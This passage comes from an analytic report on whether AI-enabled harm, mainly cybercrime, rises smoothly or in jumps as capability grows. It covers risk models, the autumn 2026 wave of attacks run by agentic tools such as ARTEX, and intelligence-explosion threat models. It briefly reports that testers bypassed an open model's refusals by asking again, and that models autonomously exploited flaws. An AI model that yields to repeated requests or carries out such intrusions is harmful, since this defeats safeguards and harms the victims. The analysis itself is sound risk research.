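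Defenders of thresholds reply that many exposures do not add to the background process. Some chemicals may cause tumours in rodents because high doses make cells divide faster. Low doses do not have this effect, so they would leave the background process unchanged. Defenders also point out how far regulators have to extrapolate. An animal test typically uses about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, so a chemical has to raise the tumour rate by at least a few percentage points to be detectable. To reach the risks that concern them, regulators have to extend the curve across four or five powers of ten. If the curve bends anywhere in that gap, a straight line could greatly overstate the risk.

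This is a good reply for chemicals with such a mechanism, and Crump and colleagues' result depends on additivity anyway. So the answer depends on each agent's mechanism, which human data rarely settle. Pappas (2026) notes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few hundred millirems it is far harder to separate cancers caused by radiation from other cancers. For example, if 40% of people develop cancer anyway and an exposure adds a tenth of a percentage point, a study would need about 3.8 million exposed people and as many unexposed people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

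US radiation rules have long treated some harms as gradual and others as having a threshold. In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that the probability of cancer rises linearly with dose, with no threshold, over the doses usual in radiation work, and that certain other injuries begin only above a threshold dose. It set maximum doses and also required operators to keep exposures "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider both the no-threshold model and ALARA. McDermott reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

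The NRC published its own proposal in July 2026. It would remove ALARA and keep the existing dose limits. The agency argues that the no-threshold model may lead to overly conservative protection at low doses, and it expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal retains the no-threshold model but narrows its use. The agency has therefore mostly changed its view of how much effort small risks deserve, without claiming to have found a safe dose.

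Critics on both sides remain unhappy. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, von Hippel (2026) objects to the attention given to a fringe theory that low doses are good for health. The industry's World Nuclear Association complains of a "double standard" because regulators control tiny planned doses but ignore those from food and flights (World Nuclear News, *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry*, 2026). That complaint is about consistency, and it would be just as strong if the no-threshold model were exactly right. The American Institute of Physics had reported that final rules were due in November 2026, but *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (Beyond Nuclear International, 2026) shows a campaign group still fighting a proposal in the middle of that month.

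### Crime as the background

Extending the additivity argument from carcinogens to criminals is an inference that none of these toxicologists made. But the argument requires only that an exposure add to a harmful process already under way, and AI that helps existing criminals seems to fit. Cybercrime costs the world roughly $500 billion a year without much help from AI. Among the millions of attempts each year, some presumably fail narrowly, because a phishing email is clumsy or malicious code has a bug that its author can't find. A model that helps only a little would turn some of these failures into successes.

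If so, expected harm starts rising as soon as AI gives attackers any useful help, at a rate that depends on how many attempts narrowly fail, which nobody has counted. The early rise would also be hard to detect, because a 1% increase would be $5 billion a year, a serious loss but far smaller than the uncertainty in the total.

The inference fails for attacks that nobody is already attempting. Murray and colleagues mention amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, a crime that currently has no attackers and no attempts. Since no attempts are narrowly failing, slightly better help may change nothing until a model supplies whatever is missing. Additivity is therefore a reason to expect harm from fraud and ransomware to rise smoothly, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a new kind of weapon.

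### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's cyber risk project tried to estimate these curves for particular crimes, using nine scenarios that run from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the loss per success. This is the formula for expected harm from the first section, with attempts split into two factors. To get the probability of success, they multiplied the chances of success at each step of an attack, taking the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, from incident data and expert review. Then they asked how it would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given benchmark task and every easier one.

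Human experts made these second estimates only for ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated about ten factors at five levels of task difficulty, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They then discussed the results, and each estimated again.

The experts often expected single factors to jump. They thought the chance of getting into a network would stay flat, jump and then flatten again, because the harder benchmark tasks involve the kind of flaw that gives an attacker access. They expected the chance of carrying out the final damage to stay flat and then rise sharply. They thought the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines would rise more smoothly, and the chance of gaining higher privileges there would rise only slightly. But the total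 risk calculated from their answers rose with each harder task.

The procedure may have made this orderly result more likely, because the experts saw all the tasks at once and knew which were meant to be harder. If individual experts placed sharp jumps at different levels, averaging their answers would also smooth those jumps out.

Some of the experts expected AI to help the weaker ransomware groups first, and the stronger ones only once it could solve the hardest tasks. That would spread out the thresholds, but total harm rises smoothly only if it isn't concentrated in a few groups. One claim in the experts' discussion was that eight brokers account for 80% of the listings in which criminals sell access to hacked networks, and that ransomware groups are probably similar. If a dozen groups do most of the damage, the total could rise in a dozen visible steps. The experts also doubted that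 a lack of technical skill is what keeps newcomers out. The ransomware organisation LockBit, for instance, asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI, and the largest relative increase was in amateur phishing. The expected loss was lower with AI in state espionage and in ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that existing tools would slow skilled attackers down and sometimes mislead them, which would mean that a little AI help reduces some kinds of crime. However, the researchers attribute part of the decrease to an artefact of the method. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges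 than the skewed ones in the baseline, which pulled the average down, so the decrease is poor evidence that a little AI help is harmless.

The simulated experts often attributed larger increases in risk to narrow bottlenecks. For attacks on large infrastructure sites, for example, they wrote that current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could, which describes a threshold within one scenario. They did not expect more attempts per attacker to be the main cause of extra harm in any scenario, citing the risk of detection by the police and the cost of infrastructure. A language model generated these explanations, so they are only hypotheses. In the ransomware scenario that people also assessed, the simulated total risk did not rise consistently with task difficulty, and people predicted increases that were sometimes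 more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

Expected loss in a single scenario can rise steeply because the formula multiplies four factors. If a better model raised each factor by half, the expected loss would grow about fivefold. Adding scenarios together smooths the curve only if their losses start to rise sharply at different levels of capability. This is more plausible because Murray and colleagues found that no single factor drives the increase in every scenario. However, the curve is built entirely from judgements about a few levels of capability, most of which no AI had reached, and nobody has observed the losses it describes. The researchers also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

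### An illustrative $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from different kinds of attackers. They divide the $500 billion baseline among ten types of attack in five tiers of skill, and estimate how much Mythos Preview would add each year if anyone could use it through a public service. For phishing that steals login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. They assume AI would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion.

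| Attackers and typical attacks | Yearly loss without AI | Loss added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Tier 3: ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Tiers 4 and 5: hardened targets, infrastructure, whole nations | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |

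The added harm totals $67.9 billion, 73% of it from the two low-skill tiers. For the third tier, Anterola and colleagues take the success rate of the extra attempts from The Last Ones, a range where the newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attacks. The total would be $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's rate of 2 of 10, and $49.9 billion for a model that never finishes the range. The change from no completions to 6 of 10, which looked abrupt on the range, therefore raises the total added harm by only 36%.

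This calculation is a useful illustration of how a large, ordinary kind of harm can make a jump in a rarer kind smaller relative to the total. It doesn't show that the ordinary kind grows gradually, because it assigns the two low-skill tiers the same $49.65 billion at all three levels of success. The effect also depends on how much harm those two tiers contribute, which Anterola and colleagues call a modelling choice. They picked the values for the ten types of attack so that the losses would sum to $500 billion. If AI added a tenth as much harm in the low-skill tiers, with everything else unchanged, the total would rise from $5.2 billion to $23.2 billion as the completion rate went from zero to 60%, which would look much more like a threshold.

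Other inputs are just as uncertain. The total scales with the baseline, so uncertainty in the cost of cybercrime alone gives a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the third-tier success rate by multiplying the chances of the separate steps, which gives 8.4% instead of 60% and would bring the total to about $52 billion. They leave out AI's help to defenders, although they believe defensive AI is most mature against the low-skill attacks that dominate their total. If it prevented half of the added harm in those two tiers, $43.1 billion would remain. The estimate supports the claim that AI could add billions of dollars a year to the cost of cybercrime, but it is not evidence about whether harm rises gradually or jumps as capability grows.

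### One success, or one release date

Averaging over a population smooths harm that accumulates, such as money lost to fraud. It has a different effect on a catastrophe that needs only one success. Suppose 1,000 groups want to cause the same disaster, and the time horizon each would need follows the same distribution as the firms' thresholds in the first table, with a median of 8 hours and β = 0.6. The question now is when the first group succeeds. The probability that at least one can is

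1 − (1 − F(x))¹⁰⁰⁰

where F(x) is the share of groups for which a model with time horizon x is enough. This probability passes 10% at 52 minutes and 90% at 88 minutes. The number of groups able to do it takes far longer to climb, reaching 10% of them at 3.7 hours and 90% at 17 hours.

With a large population of groups, the risk of a single catastrophe therefore rises earlier and more suddenly, because it depends on the most capable group instead of the typical one. One release that doubled the time horizon could cause most of that rise. The calculation assumes that the groups' needs are independent. If they all lack the same thing, such as a material that nobody can buy, their thresholds coincide and adding more groups makes no difference.

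Average losses also describe such events badly. In Anterola and colleagues' row for nation-scale attacks, AI adds about one attempt every four years, with a 0.1% chance of success and a loss of $10 billion if it succeeds. That averages $2.4 million a year, which is negligible beside phishing, but almost every year would bring no loss and a very rare one would bring $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which asks experts for averages, may miss extreme losses. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

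Averaging also gives less protection when everyone receives the same model on the same day. In the first table, when β is 0.6, a release that raises the best available time horizon from 4 to 8 hours makes 376 more firms vulnerable at once, even though the damage function is still gradual. How fast losses follow depends on how quickly attackers adopt the model, which also varies among criminals. Anterola and colleagues warn that this limit on the speed of losses may weaken too. If AI can run attacks by itself at machine speed, the number of attempts may depend on what the model can do instead of on how many people want to commit crimes.

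A shared model can also make outcomes correlated. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has a 50% chance of losing its $1 million. If the chances are independent, the total loss will nearly always be between $470 million and $530 million. If the firms all run the same software, and every loss depends on whether the model can find one particular flaw in it, the total will be either zero or $1 billion. The expected harm is $500 million in both cases, so a damage function based on averages would be the same.

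## How access and defence shape the harm that occurs

Attackers can use only the models they can get. The harm from a model therefore depends on how its developer releases it, how soon a similar model becomes free to download, what an attack costs, and what defenders do in the meantime. A change in any of these can raise or lower harm even if the best model stays the same.

### Release conditions

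A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use, block suspicious requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, permanently gives up these controls, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because users can often undo this training. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

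A developer that keeps control of a model can release it in stages. In the previous section's example of 1,000 firms, a release that raised the available time horizon from 4 to 8 hours made 376 more firms vulnerable at once. If the developer admitted a tenth of its users each month, and the criminals among them were spread evenly, the attacks would build up over ten months instead of starting together. The total number of attacks would fall only if firms used the time to protect themselves. Staging also does little to prevent a catastrophe that needs only one successful attack, because one capable attacker in the first group is enough to cause it.

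Attackers can also get around the controls on a closed model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists illegal resellers of model access among the sources attackers now use. A developer that finds an account used for resale can at least close it.

### The months before open models catch up

AISI estimates the delay by matching each open model to the closed model nearest to it in hacking ability. It compares the models on 70 short tasks that test single skills and on cyber ranges such as The Last Ones.

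| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Progress on The Last Ones | Cost of a run with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.19 |

A run with either Opus model costs about $85. AISI estimates from GLM-5.2's results that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released from January to September 2025. It is less confident in the comparison on cyber ranges because it has few of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

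A constant lag between leading closed models and open models delays harm from open models without changing how steeply it rises, but a shrinking lag makes it rise faster. Using the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year, so open models made about 14.5 months of the leading models' progress in 12. Open models also improve in jumps, because the best freely available model stays the same between open releases and may then improve a great deal in one day, even when the leading closed models have not changed.

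AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Suppose that each month a fifth of the firms still vulnerable fix their weaknesses. Of the 376 firms still at risk, 154 would remain vulnerable after four months, 79 after seven and 40 after ten. Openly releasing the same model would then cause a jump in harm nearly four times as large after a four-month lag as after a ten-month lag.

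### What an attack costs

A criminal who cares only about money will attack a target when

p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of trying. Suppose that breaking into a small firm earns $1,000. At $85 a run, the attack pays only if it works more than 8.5% of the time. At $1.19, it pays if it works more than 0.12% of the time. If most small firms would fall to one attempt in a hundred, none of them is worth attacking at the higher price and all of them are at the lower one. Harm would jump when the price fell, although no model had become better at hacking.

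V4-Pro gets less far than the Opus models in a long attack, so its chance of success would often be lower too. AISI's other comparison avoids this problem by looking only at short tasks that both models solved every time. These cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, about 45 times less. (Both figures use advertised prices, which may differ from the true cost of the computing.)

Computing is also only part of what a crime costs. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, describes an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. If that is common, cheaper break-ins will raise criminals' income only until they run out of people to negotiate and collect payments. Their income will then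 level off until someone automates that work as well.

### Defenders with the same models

In the fragility formula, the chance of failure depends only on the ratio of the load x to the middle point θ. If x is the attackers' capability and θ the strength of the defences, harm can stay level while both grow. With β = 0.6, attackers at 0.7θ break into 28% of firms. If they double their capability and defenders do nothing, they break into 71%. If defenders meanwhile raise θ by half, attackers break into 45%, and if defenders double it too, the share stays at 28%. Harm can therefore rise suddenly when defenders fall behind for a few months, even if attackers progress steadily.

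Defenders have been using AI to find flaws on a large scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and installing many at once can cause disruption. Johnson (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that recent outages in the US appear to result partly from widespread patching.

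David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that attackers can hand work to AI much more freely than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An exploit either works or doesn't, which gives attackers the kind of clear signal that automated tools do well with. Defenders often cannot tell whether an action has helped. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad firewall rule or a faulty patch can bring down the system it was supposed to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which takes time.

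Some defensive actions are safer to automate than others. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI now asks organisations to contain AI-driven intrusions automatically but to keep human approval for payments. Cutting off a machine by mistake is usually easy to undo, but a payment to a thief is not.

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that made it dangerous. On that view, harm would rise as attackers found old weaknesses and later fall as victims repaired them, even if models kept improving. The peak would depend on how many weaknesses defenders had fixed before attackers could find them.

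### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, giving us a first chance to compare harm with the dates models became available. The breach reports in the table are those that businesses in Japan sent to the country's privacy regulator.

| 2026 | Models and tools | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview complete The Last Ones; DeepSeek V4-Pro appears | 166 breach reports in Japan |
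| May | | 163 reports |
| June | GLM-5.2 appears | 185 reports |
| July | A free attack tool, ARTEX, appears | 212 reports |
| August | Criminals are using ARTEX by now | 235 reports |
| September | | 303 reports; start of the rise seen by the NCSC |
| October 1–16 | GitHub, a site for sharing code, no longer offers ARTEX from October 8 | 830 reports |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | NCSC describes the rise |
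| December 5 | | FBI warns of attacks worldwide since at least October |

On November 24 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model search a network for weaknesses and exploit them with little supervision. Security staff built such tools to test their own defences. Attackers now combine them with cheap, capable open models or with resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the framework ARTEX is getting the most attention and that the NCSC named five others.

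The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and thinks that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools add speed, persistence, thorough searching and low cost. In the formula for expected harm, they mainly raise the number of attempts, and also raise the chance of success against organisations that have left a known weakness open.

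Analysts at the security company CrowdStrike also see attackers succeeding with older models. Eric Loui, who tracks dozens of criminal and state groups for the company, told a conference in November that models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many of those groups. In one case, the attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina as the target, asked the model to find a way in and gave it hardly any other instructions. Ninety minutes later, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries.

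This is good evidence that attacks can jump without a jump in frontier capability. A model like Opus 4.6 had existed since February. By July anyone could download a model with similar skill on short tasks, along with a free tool to direct it, and the number of breaches rose steeply about three months later. GPT-6.2 Astra came out too late to have affected the October figures. But nobody has published how much of the activity relied on resold access, so the leading models of spring and summer may also have contributed.

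The autumn dates could also be explained by open models catching up with the April models (GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview). With the usual lag of 4 to 7 months, they would do so between August and November. AISI warned in July that its measurements could not predict this, because the April models had made unusually large jumps. The NCSC's and CrowdStrike's accounts make this explanation unnecessary, since attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with models that were already cheap.

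ARTEX also illustrates how hard it is to reverse an open release. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after GitHub stopped offering the tool, so removing the original did not stop it from spreading. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers, which means the count does not measure the number of attackers.

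### How far to trust the figures

Japan has the most detailed public count. Its Personal Information Protection Commission gives monthly figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a document on recent leaks of personal data through unauthorised access. The commission received about 10 reports a day in September and about 52 a day in the first 16 days of October. Reports had been rising since June, but at September's growth rate of 29% a month, the commission would have received about 200 in those 16 days, roughly a quarter of the actual number.

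One attack can lead to several reports. The commission notes that when a business has a contractor handle its data, both may report the same event. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and that such cases are becoming more common. An attack on November 13 breached a single service, Plaid's KARTE, and affected about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October.

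A separate count of incidents at Japanese companies more than doubled in October, rising 138% from September to 193, according to a Turkish news report, Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026). The daily rate of reports to the regulator rose fivefold. Attacks in Japan probably did jump in October, but by less than the 830 reports suggest.

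The date of a report is also an uncertain guide to when an attack happened. Businesses have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but a company that checks its systems after reading about other victims may find an intrusion from months before. But the commission's count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the true number of breaches could be higher.

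The firms in the Reuters survey saw a similar but uneven rise. Many put the October increase at between 30% and 100%, compared with either a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Sygnia, an Israeli company, reported that attacks tripled, and incidents rose 72% at Kroll and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton. Incidents were flat at Sophos and Huntress. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, but Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, called this part of "a year-long climb in volume" and said the number of severe incidents had not changed. Security companies have a commercial interest in reporting a surge, so the less dramatic accounts from Sophos, Huntress and Rapid7 are more valuable as evidence.

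Overload also distorts these numbers. On October 29, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the whole first half of the year. Once a company is full, its count of incidents handled stops rising, while a victim who calls five companies adds to the number of requests at all five.

It is even harder to tell how many attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the Japanese breaches are thought to have involved it. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, writes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they targeted, or say how many incidents there were. A few governments have been more specific. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack on the Department for Work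 and Pensions had used AI, and that Canada's government said the same of attacks on its digital infrastructure. Current tools are noisy and easy to detect, which helps investigators recognise them, but the NCSC expects that future ones may be stealthier.

Even when the rise began is unclear. In September and again in early November, Martin reported that observers had not yet seen an increase in attacks to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the marked rise had begun in September. Both accounts could be true if attackers were mostly exploiting old flaws, or if the agency recognised the pattern only after reports had accumulated. In the second case, anyone who waited for the agency to report a rise before acting would have lost up to about 12 weeks.

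Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. One way to find out is to compare attacks that carry the marks of known AI tools with attacks that do not. The FBI has published some of these marks. If the October jump occurred only in attacks with the marks, AI was probably the cause. If it occurred in both groups, something else must have contributed, such as better detection or more publicity.

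There is even less evidence about money. The Reuters survey covered insurance firms, but its results are counts of incidents, requests and working hours, with no total for claims or losses. The one large sum is the $6 billion that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, and the article does not say that they used AI. That is more than a third of all losses reported to the FBI in 2024, so a single theft could make yearly losses jump regardless of how the number of attacks changed.

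The indirect signs of severity conflict. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, but Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents, which suggests that each took more work. In Japan, 22 of the reports in early October concerned leaks affecting more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months combined, though some of the 22 may describe the same event. The number of attacks very probably jumped in October, but it is uncertain whether the financial harm did.

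### Slow institutions and fast attackers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This is an argument for a gradual rise in harm over time. Before a hospital or a bank can hand important work to a new model, it has to test the model, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Organisations do this at different speeds, so even a sudden advance in capability would spread slowly.

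Attackers, however, don't need an institution's permission. A criminal has no regulator to satisfy and loses little if the model makes a mistake. Attackers began misusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July. Chismon's comparison strengthens this objection, because the organisations that have to defend themselves are slow to change. They need approval to change live systems, and attackers this autumn exploited weaknesses that those organisations should already have fixed. Slow institutional change delays defence much more than attack, so it makes this kind of harm rise more steeply with capability.

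Attackers also took time. About half a year passed between the first completions of The Last Ones in April and the jump in breach reports in October. Somebody had to build a convenient tool, other people had to hear about it and learn to use it, and according to the FBI, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Human adoption therefore set the pace to some extent, but it took months, and a large organisation can easily take longer than that to replace an old computer system.

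Kapoor and colleagues' argument is more convincing for harm that organisations cause through their own use of AI, such as bad automated decisions about loans or medical care, because that harm can't grow faster than organisations adopt AI. For misuse, their most relevant point is that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. The NCSC's finding that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn attacks supports this.

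## Feedback loops that create real critical points

Each jump in harm described so far had a particular cause, such as one hard step becoming feasible, many firms running the same software, or a release reaching everyone on one day. A self-reinforcing process can have a critical point without any such cause, even when all its inputs change smoothly.

### Chain-reaction arithmetic

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, and the split releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

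1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and a real reaction stops only when the fuel runs short or flies apart.

Each collision follows the same physics below and above the critical point. As an operator slowly adds uranium, k rises slowly, and at some amount the reaction changes from dying out to sustaining itself. Changing the scale of the horizontal axis does not remove this threshold.

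A threshold of this kind can still be predictable. The total grows tenfold between k = 0.9 and k = 0.99, and its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1. Reactor operators plot this reciprocal as they load fuel and extend the line to predict the critical amount before they reach it. Growth can also be slow just past the critical value. At k = 1.01, each round of splits is only 1% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 70 rounds, which is less than a tenth of a second if a round lasts a thousandth of a second and nearly six years if it lasts a month.

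### Chimpanzees, humans and AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task, would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably" and gives the chain reaction as its first argument. Smooth progress on a graph does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because k also rises smoothly through the critical point.

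Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, but it has the same main parts and no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans have been to the moon, so at some point small improvements must have added up to a huge difference in what the species could do. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know what made the difference. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked. They therefore cannot say how close AI is to a similar point. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new design and ten years of research.

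The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is a single case, and size alone doesn't explain the history of AI well. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (the size of GPT-4 is an unofficial estimate). That equals five or six successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains, and none of them opened a comparable gap in ability. Humans may also owe their lead more to accumulated knowledge than to any one brain, since people 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but could not build spacecraft. Knowledge builds up if each generation passes on slightly more than it loses and fades if it passes on slightly less. That would be a real critical point, but Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI may not face the same one, because language models had some knowledge of language and science from the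 start. The comparison makes a threshold in the effects of intelligence plausible but doesn't show where it would lie for AI.

Their third argument is that AI may become able to build better AI, which then builds still better AI. This argument is about how fast capability grows, whereas the chimpanzee comparison is about how much a slightly more capable mind can do. The loop is also easier to study, because people already do AI research and leave records of it.

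Yudkowsky and Soares say that their main conclusion does not depend much on thresholds. It requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, however long that takes. They care about thresholds because thresholds would leave less time to act once the danger is obvious. Refuting every threshold argument would therefore not refute their book. Even if someone proved that AI research will explode, they would still have to show that the resulting AI is deadly.

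### The critical value for AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson quantify the feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Progress then has to come from software, such as better algorithms, data and training methods.

In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each lasts three quarters as long as the one before, so by the chain-reaction formula any number of doublings fits within 2/(1 −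 0.75) = 8 months. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before it became infinite.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. With r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. In general, each takes

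2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a first doubling that takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 54 months | 91 years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 14 months | 46 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 20 months |
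| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 8 months | 12 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 5 months | 5 months |

The threshold at r = 1 is real, but its effects take time to appear. At r = 0.9, the first thousandfold improvement takes less than twice as long as at r = 1.1, but the second takes about eight times as long. Someone watching the first few doublings would not see a sudden change as r passed 1. Progress can also be fast below the threshold. At r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare with a year of today's progress from software and hardware together.

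Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing past software progress with the growth in human research. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Central estimates for four other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use newer estimates for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Assuming an initial software doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that after full automation, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's 22 authors, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work.

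These estimates are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1. Two of the three 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues report include values below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the three estimates, argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that such calculations rest on weak data and misspecified models. For example, they measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly during the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

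### Compute, human tasks and training time

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, so a company with millions of automated researchers and the same chips as before may have more ideas than it can test. Chan and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI had expert-level AI that cost no more to run than today's, it could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Whether so much labour would help depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

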